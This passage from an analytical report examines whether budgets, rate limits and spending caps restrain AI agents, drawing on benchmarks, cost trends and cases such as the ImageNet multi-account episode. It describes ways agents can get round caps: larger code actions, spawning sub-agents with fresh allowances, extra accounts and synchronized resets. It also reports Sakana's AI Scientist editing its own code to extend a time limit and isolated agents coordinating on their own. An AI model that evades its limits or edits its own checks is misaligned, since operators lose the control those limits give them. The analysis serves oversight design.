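INTENT, a planning method, checks each call before the agent makes it. A second model simulates the rest of the task, assuming every call returns what the agent needs, to identify the calls the agent is likely to make. INTENT then estimates each call's chance of success and divides the call's price by that chance, because a call that works half the time takes two attempts on average.

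Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans three calls priced at 10, 15 and 15, for a total of 40. If the first has a 50% chance of success and the others 75%, each has an expected cost of 20. INTENT estimates the plan's cost at 60 and blocks the first call, unless the operator has told it to take more risk. When it blocks a call, it shows the agent the projected calls and their chances of success so the agent can look for a cheaper plan.

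| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved within budget | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and spending shown to the agent | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Search that abandons any path over budget | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Much of the gain for GPT-4.1 mini came simply from enforcing the budget. The simple search that backs out of paths that would exceed the budget scored 14 points higher than only showing the agent its spending, and INTENT added another 19. BATS, which did well when every call cost the same, helped GPT-5 nano less than the simple search did. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agents that only saw their spending, and the 50-unit budget didn't count tokens. INTENT is therefore worth using mainly when tools are expensive and tokens are cheap.

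In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced BAVT, a method that explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a tree. After each step, the model scores how much progress the step made. The software then randomly chooses a branch to extend, favouring those with higher scores. This preference grows stronger as the budget runs down, because the software raises each score to the power 1/f, where f is the fraction of the budget left.

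If one branch scores 0.8 and another 0.4, the software picks the higher-scoring branch two thirds of the time when the budget is full. It picks that branch 80% of the time with half the budget left, 94% with a quarter left, and about 99.9% with a tenth left. The agent therefore explores widely at first and later focuses on finishing its most promising branch.

Li and colleagues compared BAVT with a method that makes several independent attempts and takes a vote among their answers. They used four sets of questions that take several searches to answer. With the model GPT-OSS-20B and five tool calls, BAVT got 33.8% exactly right. The voting method got 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. Token limits rose in proportion to the calls, so BAVT matched the voting method's 20-call result with a quarter of the call and token budget.

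A separate comparison with 10 calls isolates the effect of the budget rule. The voting method scored 26.8%. A tree that chose branches at random scored only 21.5%, because it scattered its calls. Adding the progress scores raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and making the choice depend on the remaining budget added nearly eight points more, bringing it to 38.8%. The model itself did no budgeting beyond a rough plan at the start.

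### Hurrying near a limit

Some models change their behaviour as they approach a limit, even when nobody has asked them to budget. In the best-known reports, that limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The window fills as an agent works, much as a total budget runs down.

Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, met this problem when it switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. The company called this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of how many tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low.

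This error differs from the optimism that Lin and colleagues measured. An optimistic agent underestimates what a task needs and runs out of budget before finishing, whereas an agent making this error underestimates what it has left and stops too soon. An agent could make both errors at once, and an operator who saw only the unfinished task might not be able to tell which had caused it.

Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to stop the model from finishing early. It also found a simpler remedy, which was to turn on a version of the model with a million-token context window but let it use only 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally because it was never close to the limit it could detect. An agent's behaviour can thus depend on the limit it detects, which may differ from the one operators enforce.

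Sonnet 4.5 also made many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious as the context window filled up, the same spending pattern that the Budget Tracker's instructions recommend. Cognition took the behavior as a sign that training had taught the model how much text its calls produce.

Anthropic saw the same early finishes in its tests of Sonnet 4.5. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't prevent them, so its engineers had to start a new agent with an empty context window and a written handover, which made runs slower and more expensive. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour disappeared when they used the same set-up with Claude Opus 4.5, and the resets were no longer needed. Reports about how a particular model handles limits can therefore go out of date quickly, and the models in all these experiments are older than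 the best ones available in December 2026.

### Countdowns and enforced limits

Developers can now show some models a budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of the tokens left for a whole task, which the model sees as it works. The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and replies, and each piece of text counts once, however often the software resends the conversation.

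The countdown is advisory. Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to finish, and a separate limit cuts off any single reply that gets too long. If the budget is far too small for the task, Claude may refuse to start, attempt only part of the work or stop early. Anthropic's example is 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. It advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget large enough for 99% of them.

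An accounting mistake can also make an agent hurry. If the developer's software subtracts the tokens already used while also resending the full conversation, the countdown falls faster than it should, and Claude wraps up while it still has budget left.

Researchers use similar methods. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, an experiment on how models divide up work, the software tells the model how much budget is left each time it uses another tenth of its budget. At nine tenths, the software sends the instruction "FINISH NOW". The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) have to look up how much time and budget for model calls they have left, and the run stops when either runs out.

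Anthropic also offers a spending cap that it enforces. According to Avilla's *Budgets* (2026), when a session's cost reaches the cap, the agent pauses with its files and conversation intact. The operator can then raise the cap and let it continue. This makes it less risky to start with a low cap, because the agent doesn't lose its work if the cap turns out to be too low.

A limit is only reliable if the agent can't change it. In 2024, when experiments run by Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research, hit a time limit, the system tried to extend it by editing its own code instead of making the experiments faster.

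### Saving for later and waiting for more

Some researchers have studied how to keep part of a budget for later in a task. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) studies agents that plan to do something later and can spend queries on checking whether the time has come. Under one of its rules, the agent checks more often when its remaining budget is large relative to the expected number of remaining steps.

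This pacing had mixed results. On one benchmark, it raised quality from 0.760 to 0.770 at the tightest budget, but used a third more queries. At the two largest budgets, it used 21 and 15 more queries without any gain. On another benchmark, it raised accuracy at the larger budgets with less than half an extra query on average. Spreading a budget evenly is evidently not always worth the extra queries, since an agent may spend what it has saved on unnecessary checks.

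*PORA* (2026) comes closer to banking. Before each action, a controller gives the model a short or long allowance for reasoning, based on the task so far, the remaining budget and the number of decisions left. A short allowance on an easy step leaves more for a hard one. But the controller makes these choices for the model, and the budget is never replenished.

An agent with a total budget may have a reason to save calls for a more important step, but it gains no extra calls by waiting. Waiting allows a larger burst later only if the allowance refills over time, as in a token bucket.

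None of the experiments above gives a language-model agent an allowance that refills. If anyone has run such an experiment, it isn't well known. There seems to be no published case of a language-model agent passing up useful actions to save up for a later burst. The evidence about AlphaStar doesn't settle whether language-model agents would do this, because AlphaStar could make its bursts without saving up for them.

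To save up actions deliberately, an agent would have to know its current allowance, how fast the allowance refills and the most it can hold. A counter like the Budget Tracker could supply the current allowance, but the agent would also need a clock and the limiter's settings. It would then have to predict how many actions the burst will take, which the tested models did poorly. An agent that expects to need 30 actions for a job that takes 50 will start too soon and run out in the middle, unless the refill rate is high enough to cover the shortfall.

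To save up actions for a burst, an agent would also have to judge that a later opportunity is worth more than acting now, and then wait for it. The experiments with total budgets don't measure this. The basic search agents left calls unused because they had finished or given up and had no later use for them.

Agents' weakness at these skills gives an operator only limited protection. The planning methods and *PORA* use outside software to control an agent's spending, and a developer could just as easily write a program that holds an agent's calls until its bucket is full. An agent that can write and run code could write such a program itself. The bucket may also fill without any planning while the agent waits for a slow tool.

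A direct test could use the ticket sale described earlier. Each agent would receive ten permits an hour, in a bucket that holds up to 50, and would have small, useful jobs to do before the sale. Researchers would tell one group of agents that 60 tickets go on sale in the sixth hour, and tell another group nothing. If the informed agents left more of the small jobs undone and entered the sale with more permits, they would be banking permits. Repeating the test with the same jobs but no cap would help rule out other reasons for the delay, such as a tendency to stop work before any important event.

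## Larger actions, cheaper computing and extra accounts

An agent can do more than its operator intended without saving up permits. It can fit more work into each counted action, or get more work from each dollar as models become cheaper. Several agents can also share a job, each using its own allowance. In all three cases, activity grows while every counter stays within its limit, and no agent has to plan ahead or wait.

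### Code as an action

A tool call runs one tool once, but an agent can instead write a short program for the software to run. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents use code for all their actions. Code can contain loops, so one action can apply the same tools to every item on a list.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. The model has to write two separate outputs if it makes single calls, but it can make both calls from one script if it writes code. A loop over 10,000 items takes no more code than a loop over two, and a limiter that counts scripts counts one in either case.

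*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the two methods direct and programmatic tool calling. With direct calls, every result goes into the text that the model reads on its next pass. With programmatic calls, the results stay in the program's variables, and the model reads only what the program prints. An agent can therefore search 10,000 records and read a single total.

To test the methods on larger jobs, the researchers doubled the amount of data behind each task three times without changing the instructions. With direct calls, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 95% of the smallest versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 42% of the largest. With programs, it solved more than 90% at every size. The comparison may favour programs, because the researchers selected tasks that this model could sometimes solve with programs at every size.

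Batching, which means putting several items into one request, has a similar effect without any code. For example, a mail service may accept a list of addresses, and a database may delete every record that matches a condition. OpenAI's advice to put several tasks in each request is another example.

### How much code reduces the count

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 5.5 turns with code and 7.6 with single calls in JSON, a structured text format. It solved 74% of the tasks with code and 52% with JSON. Code took fewer turns partly because it succeeded more often, since a failed run could continue to the tenth turn. If every failed run used all ten turns, the successful ones averaged about 4.0 turns with code and 5.4 with JSON.

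With newer models, different counts can diverge widely. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for agents to act in two sets of simulated office work. TheAgentCompany covers jobs at a software company, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. The agents made single tool calls, wrote programs restricted to the same tools, or used only a shell, which runs almost any command on a computer. The table gives median counted calls for two models combined, and average costs and scores for Claude Opus 4.8.

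| How the agent acts | TheAgentCompany: calls | Cost per task | Score | APEX-Agents: calls | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls | 14.0 | $1.20 | 44.9% | 13.0 | $0.73 | 41.1% |
| Programs using the same tools | 8.8 | $0.64 | 52.9% | 9.5 | $0.61 | 40.1% |
| Shell only | 12.8 | $0.37 | 69.4% | 7.5 | $0.48 | 48.5% |

On TheAgentCompany, switching from single calls to a shell cut the number of counted calls by only 9%, but it cut Opus's cost by 69% and raised its score. A limiter that counted calls would have recorded almost no change. The saving was smaller for GPT-5.5, the other model, whose cost fell from $0.66 to $0.56.

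The call counts leave out actions inside a program or a shell command. Programs typically made two tool calls each, so 8.8 programs made roughly 18 calls, compared with 14 for the agent making single calls. On APEX-Agents, the same calculation gives 19 calls, compared with 13. The call count therefore fell by about a third on the first set of tasks and a quarter on APEX-Agents, while the number of operations probably rose. The estimates of 18 and 19 are rough because they multiply one median by another and many of the programs reported errors.

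Counting calls misses more of what an agent does when it uses a shell. On TheAgentCompany, a typical shell call contained four commands, which comes to about 50 per task. Over a quarter of the calls also contained loops or similar instructions, so a command that appears once may have run many times.

In this office work, one counted program usually did the work of two tool calls. A program is likely to do the work of thousands only when a job repeats the same step many times, such as sending messages or deleting records.

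Writing code also reduces the number of tokens an agent uses. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave three models 119 simulated office tasks, such as looking up customers and adding up invoices. Writing scripts instead of making single calls cut token use by 84% for Qwen3.8-27B, 70% for Gemma-4-26B and 90% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Qwen's success rate rose from 86% to 99%. With a budget of a million tokens, it could have solved about 32 tasks using single calls and 227 using scripts.

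Some of that saving is unrelated to loops, because the software in the single-call version sent the model descriptions of all 42 tools on every pass, whereas the script-writing agent looked up only the tools it needed. Rai's set-up also allowed each agent at most three script runs per task. Qwen still had a 99% success rate, which shows that a cap on actions does little to restrain an agent that can make each action larger.

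Not every agent could take advantage of scripts. The scripts depended on notes describing what each tool returns, because an agent has to write the whole script before seeing any results. When Rai removed the notes, Gemma's success rate fell from 89% to 66% and Nemotron's fell from 56% to 16%, while Qwen's barely changed.

### What each unit misses

Suppose an agent has to send a message to 1,000 people. It can make one tool call per message, write a script that loops over a file of addresses, or write a script that passes the whole list to the mail service in one request. The table assumes that each single-message call and its result add 150 tokens to the conversation, and that a script and its output add 400. The table leaves out the initial instructions.

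| Method | Requests to the model | Tool calls | Tokens the model reads | Requests to the mail service | People who get a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 1,001 | 1,000 | 75 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Script with a loop | 2 | 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Script with a list | 2 | 1 | 400 | 1 | 1,000 |

The 75 million tokens come from rereading the earlier calls and results on every pass, so the total grows with the square of the number of calls. Anthropic's input limit exempts stored text, so it would not count most of these tokens, but it would still count about 150,000 tokens of new text. With a script, the text stays about the same length however long the job is. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) highlights this advantage because it lowers costs. However, a token count then no longer reflects the size of the job.

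A request count doesn't measure how much each request does, and it also depends on where the operator counts. A counter beside the model records one tool call whether a script sends 1,000 mail requests in a loop or one request containing a list. A counter at the mail service records 1,000 requests for the first script and one for the second. GitHub would refuse a script's requests after the first 5,000 in an hour, even if the developer's own counter showed a single call. But a script that deletes files on the agent's own computer may not pass through any counter.

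Token counts track the load on the provider's machines fairly well, but they miss whatever other programs do on the model's instructions.

The cost of running the model depends mostly on how many tokens it uses, so a limit on that cost misses the same things as a limit on tokens. The same budget also buys more computing each year. A limit on the money the agent spends on purchases is useful because it holds however the agent groups its orders, but it misses harmful actions that cost nothing, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

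Effects are what the agent changes in the world, such as people contacted, records deleted or dollars transferred. In the table, only the count of effects is the same for all three methods. To use such a count, an operator has to decide in advance which effects matter and be able to observe them. Effects of the same kind can also differ in importance. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a company's only backup both count as one deletion.

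How easily an operator can count an agent's effects depends on how the agent acts. In *ProgAgent*, every tool call from a program passes through software that forwards it to the right tool, and an operator could count calls there. A shell may have no single place to count, because its commands can change files and contact websites directly. In Mak and colleagues' tests, the shell gave better results than restricted programs, usually at a lower cost. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to choose the shell, even though its effects are harder to count.

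### What $100 a day buys

A spending cap fixed in dollars lets an agent do more as models get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

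In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question, so $100 paid for about 330 questions. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question, so $100 paid for about 250,000.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, a cap of $100 a day would buy in one year what $1,300 a day buys now, and in two years what $16,900 a day buys now. This assumes that the cost of the agent's work falls as fast as the cost of achieving the test scores, that the operator switches to the cheapest model that does the work equally well, and that nobody changes the cap.

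The rate varies with the type of task and with how long ago a model first reached the score.

| Measure | Yearly fall in cost | What $100 buys after a year, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | $470 |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | $700 to $1,000 |
| Overall | 13-fold | $1,300 |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | $1,600 to $1,900 |
| Newly reached scores | 75-fold | $7,500 |

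The last row overstates a full year's change, because prices fall more slowly as a score gets older. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that vary even more widely, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. By all of these estimates, a fixed dollar cap gets looser over time, but none gives a dependable figure for a particular agent.

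The cost of an agent's work may also fall more slowly than the cost of answering test questions. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that real work includes retries, checks and a person's approval, which a test score leaves out. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Another reader suggests that investors' money is keeping prices low. If so, prices could rise again, but until then the cap is just as loose as if the technology had become cheaper.

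Many operators will also spend the savings on a better model instead of on more work from an equally good one, so the same cap will allow harder tasks rather than 13 times as many. If the cap is meant to limit harm, this may be no better than allowing more tasks.

At the overall rate, the amount of work that $100 buys doubles about every 14 weeks. To keep that amount constant, an operator would have to cut the $100 cap to $53 after three months, $28 after six, $15 after nine and $8 after a year.

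Falling prices also give an agent a reason to wait if its total budget is set in dollars rather than calls. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a dollar saved for a week buys about 5% more computing. Prices actually fall in jumps, when companies release new models or announce cuts, so an agent that knew a cheaper model was coming could gain much more by waiting a few days. A cap on purchases such as concert tickets doesn't loosen in this way, because cheaper models don't lower ticket prices.

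More efficient methods add to the effect. At the costs Mak and colleagues measured, $100 is enough for Opus 4.8 to attempt about 83 TheAgentCompany tasks with single calls, or 270 with a shell. If the cost of equally good work then fell 13-fold, $100 would cover about 3,500 tasks with a shell.

### Adding up separate allowances

If N agents each have their own token bucket, together they can take up to Nb + Nrt actions in time t, which is N times the limit for one agent. With the earlier example's depth of 300 and refill rate of one a second, 20 agents can take 7,200 actions in a minute, compared with 360 for one. If each agent can act 20 times a second, the group can take about 6,300 of those actions in the first 16 seconds. A single bucket shared by all 20 would still allow only 360 in the minute.

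A group of agents can carry out a large burst of actions without saving up many permits. In the earlier ticket sale, an agent with ten permits an hour needed a bucket depth of at least 50 to buy 60 tickets in one hour. With a depth of one, it could buy at most 11, however long it had waited. Six such agents could buy 66, though none had saved more than one permit. An operator who chooses a small depth to rule out a harmful task has to consider how many agents might work on it together.

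An agent that can start other agents can also avoid waiting for a refill if the operator's software gives each new agent its own token bucket, because a bucket normally starts full. Suppose the agent starts a new one every ten seconds, the spacing that GitHub enforces between assignments. If each new agent starts with 300 permits, the starting allowances alone provide 30 actions a second, 30 times one bucket's refill rate.

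This matters most when the agents work towards the same goal. An operator may divide a job among them, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that agents meant to be isolated from one another may also coordinate on their own.

### Resets at the same moment

When many agents' fixed windows reset at the same time, their bursts can coincide. Suppose 20 agents each have a limit of 300 actions per five-minute window, and all the windows reset at 12:05. Each agent can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after it, so together they can take 12,000 actions within half a minute.

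If the windows instead reset 15 seconds apart, the group can take at most 6,300 actions in any half-minute. Every agent can still use up its current allowance, but only two or three get a new one during that time. Staggering the resets roughly halves the largest burst but doesn't change the long-run average.

Agents can cause such a burst without planning it. If several reach their limit in the same busy window, their software may retry all the refused requests as soon as the limit resets. A spending cap that covers a longer period can also allow a burst. Twenty agents with daily caps of $100 each that reset at midnight can together spend two days' allowance, $4,000, in the minutes around midnight if they work fast enough.

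Token buckets have no reset time, but an outage or a quiet weekend can fill all of them, and every agent can then make its largest burst at the same time. OpenAI's general resets of Codex quotas also restore many users' allowances together. Anthropic assigns each account its own weekly reset time, which spreads out the resets.

### The ImageNet test server

In 2015, a research team showed how far extra accounts can undermine a per-account limit. In the ImageNet challenge, teams competed to build programs that recognised what was in a photograph. They submitted their programs' answers to a test server for scoring, and the rules allowed two submissions a week.

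On June 2, 2015, the ImageNet organisers reported that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015 (ImageNet, 2015). At the limit of two submissions a week, one account could have made about 48 in that time, and 30 accounts could have made about 1,440. The team therefore made around four times as many submissions as one account was allowed, but only about a seventh of what its accounts could have made together.

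The submissions also came in bursts, with more than 40 in the five days from March 15 to March 19. If the server limited each account to two submissions a week, sending that many took at least 21 accounts, or 11 if the limit reset during those five days.

A team that can test many slightly different programs can report only the best score, which will be partly due to luck. It can also use the results to decide what to develop next, so that its program becomes tailored to the test photographs. Both advantages depend on the total number of results the team sees, so counting each account separately didn't measure what the organisers cared about.

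The organisers said the team's results weren't directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. In a message they published with the statement, Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf for what he called a mistake. Baidu held its own inquiry and dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015), "We didn't break any rules."

The team argued, in a statement quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, that the limit applied to each person. Its paper had five authors, so on that reading the team could have submitted about 260 times. The article replies that no other team seems to have read the rule this way, and that a limit per person would reward teams for adding members.

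The March burst broke the rule even as the team read it. Five people with two submissions a week could have made 10 in those five days, or 20 if a new week began partway through, but the team made more than 40. The figure of 260 is a total for half a year, but the limit was weekly, and the organisers' rule didn't let anyone carry unused submissions forward.

An operator who caps AI agents must also decide whether the limit applies to each running copy, each account, each customer, or everyone working towards the same goal. Running copies and accounts are the easiest to count, but an agent or customer can often create more of them.

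### Many accounts, each fairly quiet

People now use AI models through extra accounts on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts that broke the company's rules. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the period. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

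In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave counts for several more operations. The largest made over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The table shows the average use per account where the counts are enough to calculate it.

| Operation | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
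| Second | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Third | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |

Even on the busiest day, the average account in the largest operation made one exchange every 100 seconds, or about 860 that day. Anthropic lists a limit of 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, which would let a single customer make 860 requests in 13 seconds. A limit applied to each account separately would probably not have blocked any of the operation's requests.

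Under that request limit alone, one account could have handled the whole day's traffic, since 4,000 requests a minute comes to 5.76 million a day. The token limit would have been much tighter. At 400,000 output tokens a minute, 3 million exchanges in a day could average only about 190 tokens per reply, which is too short for much programming or detailed reasoning. Those limits apply to a newer model than the ones used in these operations, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

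According to Anthropic, the operations used the accounts mainly to get around its ban on use from certain countries. The counts don't prove that anyone opened accounts to get around rate limits, but anyone who opens thousands of accounts also gets thousands of separate allowances.

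## Whether caps reduce what an agent can achieve

Even a cap that an agent can't get around may only slow it down. In the running example, the agent can take 20 actions a second, and its token bucket holds 300 permits and gains one a second. Without a cap, a job of 2,000 actions takes 100 seconds. With the token bucket, the agent uses the 300 stored permits and has to wait for the other 1,700, so it still finishes the job, but in about 28 minutes. A total budget of 1,000 actions would stop the agent halfway, however long it waited.

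### Delay and prevention

If the bucket starts full, a job of N actions takes N/p or (N − b)/r seconds, whichever is longer. The table shows this time for jobs of different sizes.

| Actions in the job | No cap | Token bucket | Total budget of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 12 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 2,000 | 100 seconds | 28 minutes | Stops halfway |
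| 20,000 | 17 minutes | 5½ hours | Stops at 5% |

The token bucket doesn't delay the smallest job, but it slows very large jobs by a factor approaching 20, the ratio of the agent's peak rate to the refill rate. It would never slow an agent that waits three seconds for the model before each action, because that agent uses permits more slowly than they arrive.

A rate limit that would otherwise only delay a job can prevent it if the job has a deadline. If the job is worthless after D seconds, the agent can take at most b + rD useful actions. With a ten-minute deadline, that is 900 actions, so a job that needs 2,000 fails, as it would under a total budget of 900. Most experiments on long agent runs limit total tokens, money or time, so their results apply directly to total budgets. They apply to rate limits only when something, such as a deadline, ends the work.

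For example, suppose an operator limits an agent to 100,000 tokens a minute. The agent can use 2.5 million tokens in 25 minutes and 50 million in a little over eight hours. An experiment that compares those two budgets also measures what the agent could do under this limit in 25 minutes and in a full working day.

### How success grows with the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made that comparison for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a self-contained task. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at the 50-million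 limit cost about $10.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the best models, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, raised the horizon about sevenfold, from about two hours to about 14.

Both horizons are rough, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. Some models also do much better than the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of those tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

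A token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands for a minute of work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent limited to 100,000 tokens a minute would take at least five hours to use that many.

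A large budget doesn't make up for a lack of ability. With 100 million tokens per run, the newer of two Mythos Preview versions finished the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, stalled after step 11 with the same limit. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.478 using 34.5 million.

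These curves may understate what an agent can do with a small budget. Researchers usually run an agent with a large budget, record when it succeeds, and count only the early successes as its result for a smaller budget. But an agent told that its budget is small might skip some checks and finish sooner. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raises this problem in a review of ways to measure agents' ability and says the size of the effect is unclear.

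*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research team, measured progress against time instead of tokens. Five models worked on 134 tasks, including scientific problems, software and mathematical proofs, for 12 hours each. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, but the average across all tasks closely followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

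The formula can help distinguish delay from prevention. If a rate limit makes all of an agent's work k times slower, and progress depends only on the work done, then t_mid becomes k times longer and S_max stays the same. For example, if S_max is 100, β is 1 and t_mid is two hours at full speed, then after 12 hours the agent scores 86 at full speed, 75 at half speed and 23 at a twentieth. It needs 24 hours to reach 86 at half speed, and ten days at a twentieth.

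So a rate limit reduces what an agent can achieve the most when the deadline arrives while the agent is still making rapid progress. An agent that has already made most of its progress loses little by working at half speed.

### Where a larger budget adds little

A larger budget raises success on only some kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five well-known tests. The table shows the average gains across the models.

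| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

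The two programming rows show little gain partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench is a clearer case of a budget that doesn't matter, since more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. When the models received no feedback on their answers, at least 92% of runs on every test except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and most of those runs had tokens left.

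In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) found strongly diminishing returns on a harder problem with much larger budgets. Six models tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each run could last five days and cost up to $10,000, including the computers for experiments. The models started from a record of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while two older models made no real progress.

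METR estimated that human programmers spend about $2,500 worth of time for each 1% improvement. By this estimate, people would start to achieve more than Opus 4.8 at a budget of about $3,300, and more than GPT-5.5 at about $2,300. If the human cost were $10,000 for each 1%, the figure for GPT-5.5 would rise to $9,400.

Those two figures also show that GPT-5.5 gained little from its later spending. At each crossing point the agent has matched what people would do with the same money, so it had gained about 0.92% by $2,300 and 0.94% by $9,400. A cap of $2,300 would barely have reduced its gain. METR's set-up encouraged agents to run many expensive experiments, so a thriftier agent might reach the flat part of the curve after spending even less.

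METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, showed the same contrast between agents and people. Agents did better than human experts when both had small budgets, but worse when both had large ones. If that pattern holds for a task, a tight cap removes the part of the budget the agent would have used least well. But the models in RE-Bench are now far out of date, and newer models in METR's 2026 runs kept improving for longer.

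In other long runs, agents seem to stop well before they have run out of possible improvements. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from two sets of engineering tasks. On AutoLab, with limits of 2 to 12 hours, agents chose to stop in 66% of runs, typically after about a third of the allowed time. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Halving the limits would have left many of these runs unchanged.

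The extra time may still have been useful. Zheng and colleagues compared the runs that stopped with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score but kept going. The runs that continued gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to make AI training and serving faster or cheaper, and prompted them to continue whenever they tried to finish early. The six models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 135 of 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time. In 51 runs, it set a new best after going at least a quarter of its time without one, though only 29 of those improvements exceeded 1%.

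Whether a cap looks loose therefore depends on the software around the model. A 12-hour limit hardly restrains an agent that stops after four hours, but it may restrain the same agent once its operator adds a rule that makes it keep working. The length of the run also affected which model did best in Infrathon, with Astra leading after a quarter of the time and Opus 5.5 after half.

### One long run or several short ones

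An agent with a fixed budget can spend it all on one long attempt or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs begin to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
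| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget helped a lot with questions the models answered without tools. In the other three tests, models had to run commands and build on earlier results, so an attempt needed millions of tokens to make progress. Below the budgets in the last column, a single long run worked better. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of the newest did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten runs.

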